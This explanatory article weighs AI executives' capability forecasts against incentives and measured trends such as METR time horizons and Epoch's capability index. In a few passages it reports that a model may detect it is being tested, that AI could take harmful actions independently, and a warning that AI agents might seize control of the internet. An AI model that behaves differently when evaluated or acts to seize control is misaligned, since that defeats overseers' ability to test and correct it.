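# Will today's chatbots soon look laughably bad? AI company forecasts, their record and how to weigh them

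## What was claimed, and what would make it true

Leaders and employees of artificial intelligence (AI) companies often publicly predict what the technology will do by some date. Investors, customers and governments make plans based on these forecasts. Many of the forecasts are about chatbots, programs that answer requests in ordinary language. A chatbot runs on a large language model, which has learned from a huge body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The best-known chatbot is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI launched in November 2022. In early May 2024, OpenAI's strongest public model was GPT-4.

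On 6 May 2024 Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, spoke at the annual conference of the Milken Institute, an American think tank. "In the next couple of 12 months," he said, "I think the systems that we use today will be laughably bad." Windows Central's *OpenAI executive claims today's ChatGPT will seem "laughably bad"*, which took the words from Business Insider, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will be so good within a year* give the same quotation. Lightcap expected "much more capable" systems that would take on more complex work and act as a "great teammate" on any problem. According to Tom's Guide, he also thought that people would come to speak to the chatbot as they speak to a person, and that within a decade they would see it as no different from any other colleague. The short deadline therefore applied to how bad the 2024 systems would look, not to when people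 would see a chatbot as a colleague.

Lightcap's deadline is unclear. It was 6 May 2025 if he meant "the next 12 months" and stumbled over the phrase, or a year later if he meant a couple of 12-month periods. Both outlets used the shorter period in their headlines, though nothing in his sentence favours it. Both dates have now passed, and a fair assessment has to score the forecast against each.

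"The systems that we use today" is also vague. ChatGPT subscribers had GPT-4, but most people used the free version, which ran on a weaker model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, regretted in Swell AI's *Transcript for In conversation with Sam Altman* that the company had found no way to give free users technology at GPT-4's level. One week after Lightcap's remark, OpenAI unveiled GPT-4o, as Renbarger (2024) reported in *OpenAI & Google Square Off… Anthropic Nabs Instagram Co-Founder*. Anyone who tests the claim against GPT-4o is using a later baseline than the one Lightcap's audience had.

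Altman had made similar remarks all spring. In March, when the podcast host Lex Fridman asked him about GPT-4's most impressive capabilities, he said, "I think it kind of sucks." The remark is much milder in context. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, he also called GPT-4 an amazing thing, and he was judging it against what he expected to come next. He said people had marvelled at its predecessor, GPT-3, and now found it "unimaginably horrible". He expected GPT-5 to improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

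He was blunter at Stanford University, in a talk that the university posted on 1 May. When the interviewer called ChatGPT phenomenal, Altman replied that it was "mildly embarrassing at best". He called GPT-4 "the dumbest model any of you will ever, ever have to use again", and "by a lot" (Stanford eCorner, *The Possibilities of AI*, 2024). He also claimed "a high degree of scientific certainty" that GPT-5 would be a lot smarter than GPT-4. He gave no date for either claim. The claim about GPT-4 is also odd to test, because a single cheap model weaker than GPT-4 would refute it if people later had to use that model, however good the best models became.

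### Four readings of "laughably bad"

Lightcap may have meant that the 2024 systems would look *far weaker on hard tasks*. Altman admitted to Fridman that GPT-4 seldom managed a ten-step problem on its own. On this reading, the claim is true if, by the deadline, new models complete most of a set of demanding tasks on which GPT-4 nearly always fails, and false if their scores are close to GPT-4's. Testers usually make such comparisons with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the result depends heavily on which benchmark they pick. A benchmark is saturated once the best models score so high that it no longer separates them, and a small gap between old and new models on a saturated benchmark is not evidence about harder work.

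METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, uses a measure with more room at the top. The time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced, is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the model's horizon, the curve has the form

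P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the probability is one half.

A time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, and a model usually finishes a "two-hour" task much faster than a person does. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a model with a two-hour horizon does not have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Horizons can be very different in other fields, and METR (2026) puts them 40 to 100 times lower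 for tasks in which a model has to operate a computer by sight.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, instead combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The calculation accounts for each benchmark's difficulty, so Epoch can put an old model and a new one on the same scale even if they have few tests in common. A point on that scale has no everyday meaning, so a reader can judge the size of a gap only by comparing it with other gaps.

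The claim could also mean that *users would rarely prefer* the 2024 systems. The evidence for this is a preference ranking, built from users' blind choices between two chatbots' answers to the same prompt. Such rankings commonly turn wins and losses into ratings, as chess federations do. On the chess scale, a model that trails by *d* points should win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)) of its contests. The threshold for "rarely" should be set before anyone looks at the data. If it means fewer than one contest in ten, the old model has to trail by about 380 points. If users still pick its answers four times in ten, the claim is false on this reading. It could still be true for hard tasks, because much of what people ask a chatbot is easy, such as writing a birthday message, and an old model may do that well.

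The phrase could also mean *too unreliable to use*. Language models hallucinate, meaning they present false statements as fact. Altman told Fridman that this would get a lot better in upcoming versions, though OpenAI would not have it "all solved this year", and that users already knew to check anything critical. Evidence that people who once relied on GPT-4 for some job now find its error rate unacceptable for that same job would confirm this reading. It would count against the reading if customers who could switch still pay for the 2024 models and are content with the results. The standard is demanding because many of OpenAI's users, whom Quartz put at 100 million a week in March 2024, evidently found the product good enough. An unaltered model makes as many errors in 2026 as it did then, so only the users' standards can have changed.

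The last reading, *embarrassing in hindsight*, depends entirely on people's standards. Altman's remark on GPT-3 is an example. He gave another in April 2024, when he and Lightcap appeared together on the investors' podcast 20VC. In the episode, *Sam Altman & Brad Lightcap @ OpenAI*, he said that doing scientific research with GPT-2, an even earlier model, "would have seemed fairly laughable". To test the claim, someone could show GPT-4's old answers, unlabelled, to people who were impressed in 2024. The claim is true if they now find the answers embarrassing rather than respectable. A forecast that succeeds only on this reading deserves little credit, because almost any product that improves quickly will eventually pass the test, and Altman was already calling ChatGPT embarrassing before Lightcap took the stage.

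The context favours the reading about hard tasks. Lightcap immediately went on to discuss greater capability and more complex work, and in the April podcast he had already said that "these models are not that good" and would soon be "really, really good". But "laughably" describes how today's chatbots would look in hindsight. Listeners had some reason to take the remark either as a measurable prediction or as a figure of speech.

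### Forecast, target or promise

A forecast is what a speaker believes will happen, a target is something the speaker can work towards, and a sales promise is meant to win a customer. Altman's statement that GPT-5 would be smarter than GPT-4 was at least partly a target, because his own company was building the product and could hold it back until it was good enough. Until April 2026 (Fortune, 2026), Lightcap oversaw OpenAI's business, operations and strategic partnerships, according to the Milken Institute's *Brad Lightcap* page. On 20VC he complained that many companies took GPT-4 for the best that models would ever get. Altman warned startups whose products merely patched the current model's weaknesses that "we're going to steamroll you". Such remarks give a buyer a reason to commit to OpenAI before the better model exists.

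One sentence can be all of these at once, and Lightcap's probably was. These kinds of statement differ in what happens if they prove false. A customer with a contract can demand money back, and an engineer who misses an internal target has to explain why. A speaker at a conference may face no consequences. The speaker's remark can still be sincere, but listeners need other reasons to believe it.

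What a statement is about matters as much as what kind of statement it is. "Laughably bad" is a claim about what the systems can do. A release date doesn't measure that. Quartz reported from the Fridman interview that OpenAI would release a new model, name unspecified, within the next year, but a company can meet such a date with a mediocre product or miss it with an excellent one still in the laboratory. Claims about usage depend on customers. Lightcap told 20VC that large companies adopt new tools slowly, even as he predicted rapid progress in the models.

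Claims about jobs or the economy are even less directly about capability. Altman preferred to ask what share of tasks AI could do, from five-second tasks up to five-day ones, instead of the usual question of how many jobs it would replace. At Stanford he said he could imagine AI with the abilities of a PhD in every field and no detectable change in the growth of world output for years afterwards, though this had not been his original intuition. If he is right, a forecast about capability could come true while growth stayed flat, so high benchmark scores would not confirm a forecast about the economy.

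A forecast can be worded so that no outcome would prove it wrong. At a later conference, Lightcap said "I think it is possible" that within four years AI would approximate artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system able to do any intellectual task that a person can. TheWrap reported this under the headline *Humans Have 4 Years Before AI Can Do Everything They Can Do*, which will be wrong if AGI fails to arrive in that time. Lightcap's statement would not be disproved, since an event can be possible and not happen.

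### Scoring a forecast

A forecast with a date and a checkable outcome is a hit if the outcome happens by that date and late if it happens afterwards. It is a miss if the outcome had not happened when someone last checked, so a forecast counted as a miss today may later count as late. The slip ratio, which measures lateness, is the time a forecast took to come true divided by the time its maker gave it.

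If GPT-4 met some agreed standard of laughable badness in November 2025, 18 months after Lightcap spoke, his forecast would be late under a 12-month deadline, and its slip ratio would be 18/12, or 1.5. Under a 24-month deadline it would be a hit, with a ratio of 0.75. If the deadline has passed and the event still hasn't happened, the forecast is a miss and we know only a lower bound for its ratio, which grows until the event happens. An average that leaves out misses will make forecasters look more punctual than they are.

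A base rate is the share of similar past predictions that came true. If 30 of 100 earlier predictions came true, 30% is a sensible starting estimate for the next one, before considering any facts particular to it. The rate depends on which past predictions are counted as similar, a set called the comparison class. That class could be every dated prediction OpenAI's executives have made, or every claim that next year's product will make this year's look bad, and the two could give very different rates. A list of predictions drawn from memory will also suffer from a selection effect, because people remember spectacular failures and triumphs better than dull successes, so the remembered cases are not typical.

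Readers can treat a new company forecast in one of three ways. They can trust it because company insiders see unreleased models and research results before anyone else does. They can discount it because the company gains when people believe it. Or they can set it aside and predict the next year or two from past trends in benchmarks, time horizons and index scores.

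## Two views of company leaders: informed insiders or interested sellers

People who trust company forecasts and people who discount them mostly agree that company leaders have both inside knowledge and a reason to exaggerate. They disagree about which should count for more.

### What insiders know

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) is a typical insider's forecast. The company expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones from 2028. It admitted it could be wrong, but said its research progress appeared to support the forecast. Outsiders can't check that because OpenAI publishes only part of its research.

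People who trust insiders would still give the forecast weight. Leaders use new models months before the public does, and their researchers can predict some results of a large training run from smaller runs. Leaders also decide how much to spend and when to release a model. Their forecasts are public, so a bad one may damage their reputation.

Insiders do see new models before the public does. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so an employee who predicted a much better chatbot in the autumn of 2022 was describing one that already existed. But early access helps insiders predict only some months ahead, and Lightcap's forecast covered one or two years. He almost certainly knew about GPT-4o, which launched a week after he spoke, but GPT-5 didn't come out until August 2025.

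Insiders can also misjudge what they have. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, wrote in a 2026 document for investors that training can give a model unexpected abilities, which the company may discover only once the model is in public use. It also admitted that a model may detect that it is being tested, which limits what the company can learn about the model's safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Such mistakes can also make forecasts too low, since staff may overlook an ability that a model already has.

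Leaders' control over money is a better reason to take them seriously. In Stanford eCorner's *Is Developing AI Worth the Money?* (2024), Altman said he didn't care whether OpenAI spent $500 million a year or $50 billion, as long as it could pay its bills and would eventually create far more value than that. Zvi's newsletter post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic has agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years and can't cancel most of the contracts. A company that expected its models to stop improving would be foolish to sign such contracts. But the money buys computing power, which may not produce the promised abilities. Much of it also comes from investors whom the company's forecasts helped persuade, so the spending isn't independent of those forecasts.

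### From training loss to useful work

The most technical part of the insiders' case concerns prediction from small experiments. A language model gives a probability to every token, or piece of text, that might come next. Developers calculate the model's loss by averaging −log(*p*) over a large body of text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means the model predicts the text better.

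By 2020 researchers had noticed that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers enlarge a model and its training text. They call such a curve a scaling law. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the most widely used form:

L(*N*, *D*) = *e* + *a*/*N*^α + *b*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens in its training text. The constant *e* is the loss that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers find *e*, *a*, *b*, α and β by training a series of small models and fitting the curve to their losses. They then use the curve to predict the loss of a large model that nobody has trained yet.

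Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), at the AI laboratory DeepMind, estimated *e* = 1.69, *a* = 406.4, *b* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94. Using ten times as many of both takes roughly a hundred times the computing power and lowers the loss to about 1.81.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known case of a company using such a curve in advance. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI correctly predicted its final loss by fitting a similar curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty.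 The predictions were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

The same report includes a task on which extending the trend led to the wrong prediction. The task asks whether a bet was sensible, whatever its outcome. Larger models had done worse on it than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did far better than all of them. OpenAI also published its predictions together with the results, so readers had to take its word that it had made the predictions first.

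Loss is easier to predict than usefulness. In the example above, a fall from 1.94 to 1.81 means the probability of the correct next token rises from about 14% to about 16%, on a geometric average. Nobody can tell from those two numbers whether the larger model can draft a contract. To predict abilities from loss, researchers need a second curve that links loss to scores on particular tasks, and this curve is much less dependable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on such curves and found that scores stayed close to a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could alter the trend completely.

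Part of the trouble comes from how testers score models. Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right. If its chance of success on each step rises steadily from 80% to 95%, its chance of finishing the task rises from about 1% to 36%. A test that counts only finished tasks will show almost no progress for a long time and then a sudden jump. Giving credit for each correct step would show the steady improvement. But according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), better scoring removes only some of the irregularity. On some tasks, models get worse as they grow, or get worse and then recover.

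The 39% figure may understate how well companies can predict their models' abilities. *Small-Scale Experiments* also describes work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that loss corresponds to ability as long as the training text stays the same, even when the models differ in size and design. A company could therefore predict a good deal if it never changed its data, but companies change their data between generations. Since 2024 they have also relied heavily on a later stage of training that uses problems with checkable answers, and the formula for loss doesn't cover that stage.

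Someone could correctly forecast a model's test scores and still not know how much use people would get from it. OpenAI made this point in its 2025 essay, calling the gap between what AI can do and how most people use it "immense". In May 2024 the company probably had good grounds to expect a lower loss from its next large model. It had weaker grounds for predicting which tasks the model would master, and even weaker grounds for predicting that users would laugh at GPT-4.

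### Marcus's case against the sellers

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, put the opposing case in *Promises are cheap* in February 2026. He was responding to "big promises" that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI business, had made to the Financial Times. His main claim is that the chief executives of technology companies have all realised that making promises has no downside for them. His example is Elon Musk, who promised in 2019 that a million robotaxis would be on the road in 2020 and later moved the date to 2026. Musk's carmaker, Tesla, still traded at nearly 400 times its earnings. Marcus attributes this to Musk's mastery of hype, and thinks that Altman, Suleyman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, use hype in the same way.

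OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, and has been under pressure to show that it can earn enough to justify that price, according to *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026). Investors who pay that much are in effect buying a forecast, because the profits don't exist yet. Engineers who take part of their pay in shares are doing the same, as are customers who build their products around a model in the hope that it will improve.

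Marcus also blames the press. He thinks editors like stories in which everything is about to change because such stories attract readers. He wants newspapers to report a speaker's conflicts of interest and past record next to each prediction, and to ask independent experts more often.

His evidence that the promises are false is weaker than his argument about incentives. He notes that a database of lawyers caught out by chatbot hallucinations grew from 112 cases to 914 in less than a year. Hallucination was clearly still a problem, but far more lawyers may have been using chatbots, so we can't tell from the count whether the error rate rose or fell. He also cites the Remote Labor Index, on which AI could do only 2.5% of a sample of online work in December 2025. That result is good evidence against claims that AI could already replace office workers, but it can't refute a forecast about later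 models.

An incentive to exaggerate makes a forecast weaker evidence, but it doesn't make the forecast false. If a company would make the same prediction whether or not its research was going well, listeners learn nothing about the research from hearing it.

### Cheap talk and early announcements

Economists call such statements cheap talk, meaning that the speaker faces no penalty if they prove false. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still inform a listener if the two sides' interests overlap enough. The further those interests diverge, the vaguer the speaker must be to be believed, and past some point the listener should ignore such talk altogether. This may be one reason company forecasts are often imprecise. Listeners can believe a seller who says "much better next year" even if they would not trust the same seller's exact figures.

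Economists have also studied companies that announce products long before they can deliver them. In the 1960s IBM announced its System/360 computers far ahead of time, and the US Department of Justice later accused it of doing so to hurt competitors. People in the industry call a product vaporware if it arrives very late or never. *Vaporware* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2005) models when customers can believe an early announcement.

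In their model a firm has some ability θ, which is the probability that its next product will be good. Customers can buy an existing product now or wait for the firm's new one, but they can't do both. The firm learns whether its product is good before it makes its announcement, and it wants customers to wait in either case. If this happens only once, every firm will promise a good product, and customers should ignore the promise. If there is a second round, customers remember who misled them. A firm with a poor product will then tell the truth only if

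δ × *m*₂ × [θπ_H + (1 − θ)π_L] ≥ *m*₁ × π_L

Here *m*₁ is the number of customers the firm loses today by being honest, and *m*₂ is the number of extra customers it gains next time from an honest record. The firm earns π_H per customer from a good product and a smaller sum, π_L, from a poor one. δ is the weight of the second round relative to the first. Because the left side grows with θ, abler firms have more to lose by lying. In the model's equilibrium, firms above a certain ability tell the truth and the others bluff.

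For example, suppose that abilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that the weaker half of firms bluff. Before any announcement, customers put the chance of a good product at 50%, and a promise raises it only to 57%. If the product then turns out to be poor, customers cut their estimate of the firm's ability from 0.50 to 0.22. But if a firm admits in advance that its product is poor, customers raise their estimate to 0.67, the same as for a firm that promised a good product and delivered it, because no bluffer would make that admission.

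Firms may also announce early to scare off rivals. According to *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware*, an established firm tends to bluff if it is bad at judging the market and an announcement would attract few customers. A firm that judges the market well announces truthfully if it would attract many customers, but otherwise does better to stay silent to avoid alerting rivals to the opportunity. Altman's warning to startups that OpenAI would "steamroll" them could have kept some out of the market, whether or not he intended that.

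These models don't fit chatbots perfectly. A monthly subscriber can use today's model and move to a better one later, so OpenAI doesn't need to make that subscriber wait. The theory fits large companies better, because a company that spends a year building its systems around one supplier will find it costly to switch.

The theory also sets conditions for the insiders' claim that a public failure damages their reputation. Franklin Fisher and his co-authors used this claim in 1983 to defend IBM, arguing that customers soon stop believing a firm that breaks its promises. But customers must be able to tell that a promise was broken. In the model of Choi and colleagues, customers always find out how good the product is, but there is no agreed test for "laughably bad". The speaker must also expect to need credibility later. Lightcap gave up his post as chief operating officer before the later of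 his two possible deadlines. A leader who thinks that the next few models will decide the race has less reason to worry about his credibility afterwards.

### Securities law and Anthropic's prospectus

Some of what company leaders say carries legal risk in America. Investors can sue a company that misled them about important facts when it sold them shares, even if the company is private. But the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives forecasts extra protection, known as the safe harbour. A company can usually defeat a private lawsuit over a forward-looking statement, such as a sales forecast, if it labelled the statement as forward-looking and added meaningful warnings about what might go wrong. It can also win if the investors fail to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false.

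The safe harbour covers only companies that already file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, and it doesn't stop the SEC from bringing its own case. Congress also excluded initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells shares to the public. A company planning an IPO must publish a prospectus, and buyers can sue over an important false statement in it without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Courts still give some protection to forecasts in a prospectus if specific warnings accompany them, so companies have a strong reason to include many warnings.

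Courts often dismiss lawsuits over vague praise, which they call puffery, because no reasonable investor would rely on it. "Laughably bad" would probably count as puffery. OpenAI was a private company in May 2024, so the safe harbour didn't cover Lightcap, but he hardly needed it, because an investor would have struggled to say which fact he had got wrong. An executive who gives a date and a number is more useful to the public but takes a greater legal risk.

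OpenAI filed for an IPO in June 2026, but it filed confidentially and said that a listing "may be a while", so the filing gave outsiders nothing to compare with Altman's speeches. On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced its own confidential filing in a short notice that followed an SEC rule on such announcements. Anthropic said that the number of shares and the price weren't set, and that the offering would depend on market conditions. The notice contained nothing about the future of AI. Anthropic then went further than OpenAI, publishing its prospectus in the autumn and listing its shares in November.

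Anthropic's prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks. The length alone is weak evidence of candour. Jay Ritter, an IPO expert at the University of Florida, pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose many risks before going public. Still, SpaceX, which also develops AI, devoted only 38 pages to them.

Anthropic's investor filing differs most clearly from the speeches on dates. Amodei warned in September that AI might be only six to 12 months from being able to direct a swarm of agents (programs that act on their own) and seize control of the whole internet. The risk factors reported in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* include no such deadline. Anthropic wrote there that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale", and that its models might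 develop too fast for its safety measures. It listed consequences such as regulation and damage to its reputation and business. Zvi, who read the filing closely, thinks the company plays down the danger "quite a lot" and tries to sound as normal as possible.

Anthropic was also more careful about money. It told investors that it didn't expect revenue to keep growing "at comparable rates", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. This was a safe prediction, since revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, about 13 times the $2.5 billion of a year earlier, and another year like that would bring it to more than $400 billion. Anthropic still made some very bold claims in the filing. It described Claude's adoption by businesses as the fastest of any technology in history, and argued that AI could change the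 world economy more deeply than electricity or the internet did. The first claim is about the past and can be checked, while the second, like Lightcap's remark about AGI, is only about what "could" happen.

### Whether warnings are advertising

Company leaders sometimes say things that seem bad for business. In an essay published on 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei urged the whole industry to slow down. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that he believed even "an extra year or two" before models became critically powerful could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time to make them safer. Altman and Musk publicly agreed with him. A leader who cared only about selling shares would be unlikely to ask for slower progress two months before an IPO.

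Sceptics reply that a warning about a product's power also advertises it. If a company says systems like its own may soon be able to take over the internet, customers and investors will conclude that those systems are very capable. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors* reported that Chinese state media saw a different motive and dismissed Anthropic's announcement as a response to Chinese competition. President Donald Trump called the concerns "a hoax".

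In his essay, Amodei forecasts that AI will soon be dangerously powerful and asks for a slowdown. The forecast is a claim about capability, so it helps Anthropic as much as any boast would. Only the request could cost the company money. A listener impressed by his willingness to make it can reasonably conclude that he is sincere, but sincerity doesn't make his dates any more accurate. People who expect AI to advance quickly are also more likely to found or join AI companies, so even perfectly honest leaders would probably be more optimistic about progress than experts in general.

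The request may also be less of a sacrifice than it appears. If every company slowed down together, Anthropic wouldn't fall behind any of them. According to Zvi, the prospectus commits Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, but puts off the rest of Amodei's plan until the whole industry agrees. Zvi also reports that the core of the business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Amodei went further on the day of the listing, promising to take "as long as is necessary" over training and release and not to bend to business pressure. Keeping that promise while competitors released better models would be expensive, and would be much stronger evidence than the essay. The evidence so far is limited. Anthropic has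 said that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July.

Advertising can't fully explain company leaders' warnings. If they were mainly meant to impress investors, the most dramatic ones would probably appear in the prospectus, but on Zvi's reading Anthropic toned them down there. Legal caution may partly explain that. The warnings also create legal risk. Several advocacy groups are suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm, and a chief executive's public statements about catastrophe could help the groups prove it. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, well above the offer price of $83, but that doesn't show whether the warnings impressed investors, who may have ignored them and looked at the revenue.

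Critics of the companies have interests as well. Jensen Huang, who called the laboratories' fears a "distraction", runs Nvidia, which sells the laboratories chips for training models and would lose business if they slowed down. Marcus has built much of his public reputation on doubting language models, and readers come to his newsletter for that. His predictions, too, carry little weight unless he stakes something on them. According to Zvi, Marcus wrote that there was not "a chance in hell" of Anthropic meeting its financial projections. Zvi replied that he would bet against anyone who offered odds to match that confidence. He also quoted a man who had bet that Anthropic's annualised revenue would not grow tenfold in 2026. The man had come to expect to lose, but after the company's slower third quarter he put his chance of winning at about 30%.

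## A third view: set the speeches aside and extend the measured trends

Someone who can't tell whether to trust a company leader's forecast can look at test results instead. METR and Epoch AI have collected results for models going back several years. The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, uses results like these in its forecasts. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over the work of improving AI by 2027. People who forecast this way think measured progress has been regular enough that speeches add little. If past results already imply much better models next year, a leader's promise of them adds no information, and a leader who promises far more than the trend suggests has to explain why progress is about to speed up.

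This approach did not exist in its present form when Lightcap made his forecast in May 2024. METR first published time horizons in March 2025, and Epoch introduced the ECI later that year. At the time of his forecast, a forecaster could extend only the scores on single benchmarks, which stop measuring progress once models get close to the maximum score.

### Extending a time horizon

If a time horizon doubles at a steady rate, its length after *t* days is

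h(*t*) = *h*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

where *h*₀ is the horizon at the start and *d* is the doubling time in days. To find *d*, METR plots the horizons of record-setting models against their release dates, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same height, and fits a straight line. METR also tried a curve that rises by equal amounts each year and one that grows ever more steeply. METR found that steady doubling fitted the models of 2019 to early 2025 much better than either.

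METR (2026) put the horizon of OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, at 121 minutes. The table starts from that figure and extends it using three doubling times, each calculated by fitting the trend line to a different stretch of the record.

| Doubling time | Models in the fit | Forecast for February 2026 | Forecast for April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 2019 to early 2025 | 5 hours | 7 hours |
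| 131 days | 2023 to late 2025 | 10 hours | 14 hours |
| 89 days | 2024 to late 2025 | 20 hours | 35 hours |

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR measured its horizon at about 12 hours. That is more than double the slowest forecast, falls between the other two, and implies a doubling time of about 115 days since o3. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. This rules out the seven-hour forecast for April but doesn't show which of the faster rates was right, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

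This comparison makes the method look better than it was, because two of the three doubling times weren't available in April 2025. The only one published by then was the slowest, about seven months, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR published the 131-day and 89-day figures in January 2026, when most of the forecast year had passed. Its first estimate for o3 was also lower, at 94 minutes. A forecaster using the numbers published at the time would therefore have expected about five hours by April 2026, less than a third of what METR found.

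METR's 2025 follow-up, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, repeated the original finding but added that the doubling time had possibly fallen to four months in 2024. Extending that faster rate from the 94-minute figure would have given a forecast of about 12 hours, which is close to the truth. But *METR time horizons now 10x/year* (2026) points out that the four-month estimate came from only six data points. People who extend trends still have to choose which part of the past to extend, and in April 2025 the better-supported trend gave a less accurate forecast.

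Small errors in the doubling time also grow quickly. After one year the fastest forecast in the table is five times the slowest, and after two years it would be about 25 times the slowest, or nearly 600 hours compared with 23. The starting value is uncertain too. METR's confidence interval for o3 runs from 74 to 201 minutes, which at a doubling time of 131 days becomes a range of 8 to 23 hours a year later. The method is useful for a year or so and much less informative after that.

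The choice of tasks also affects the measured rate. In January 2026 METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and doubled the number that take a person eight hours or more. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because the new collection gave lower horizons for old models and higher ones for recent models. The horizon of one GPT-4 version, for example, fell by more than a third, and that of another by more than half. METR thinks the new tasks follow a slightly different trend.

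The same proportional gain in the horizon may be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of human working time. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes, and difficulty rose steadily beyond that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though each is a tenfold gain.

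The 89-day doubling time is probably too short for forecasting horizons from two hours upwards, because it includes the rise from about 6 minutes (GPT-4o, May 2024) to about 60 minutes (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025). Much of that rise was through the range where longer tasks are hardly any harder. The slower pace between o3 and Opus 4.6 fits this explanation, though a comparison of two models can't confirm it.

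### From many benchmarks to one index

Epoch's method avoids dependence on a single collection of tasks. It treats each model as having an ability, *C*, and each benchmark as having a difficulty, *D*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from a large table of scores. As Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, a model earns a high rating by scoring well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as difficult if capable models can't score highly on it. Psychologists use the same kind of model, item response theory, to compare people who sat different exams. To fix the units, Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet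 at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The formula also shows why extending raw percentages is a mistake. Suppose that ability rises by 14 points a year and that a benchmark's *a* is 0.1. A score of 10% would become 31% after one year, 65% after two and 88% after three. Someone who saw the first rise and expected another 21 percentage points each year would forecast 52% and 73% for years two and three, and eventually more than 100%.

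It is better to extend the log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the score. In the formula, log-odds equal *a*(*C* − *D*), so they rise in a straight line if ability does. A rise from 2% to 4% adds 0.71 to the log-odds, close to the 0.81 added by a rise from 10% to 20%. A rise from 10% to 12% adds only 0.20, though it is also two percentage points. If ability keeps rising at the same rate, a benchmark score that goes from 2% to 4% in one year should therefore reach about 8% in the next, rather than the 6% found by extending the percentages in a straight line.

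Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives this mistake as one reason his forecasts of early 2025 were too low (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). At low scores, even a large improvement in ability adds only a few percentage points, so forecasters who think in percentages tend to be surprised when scores suddenly climb.

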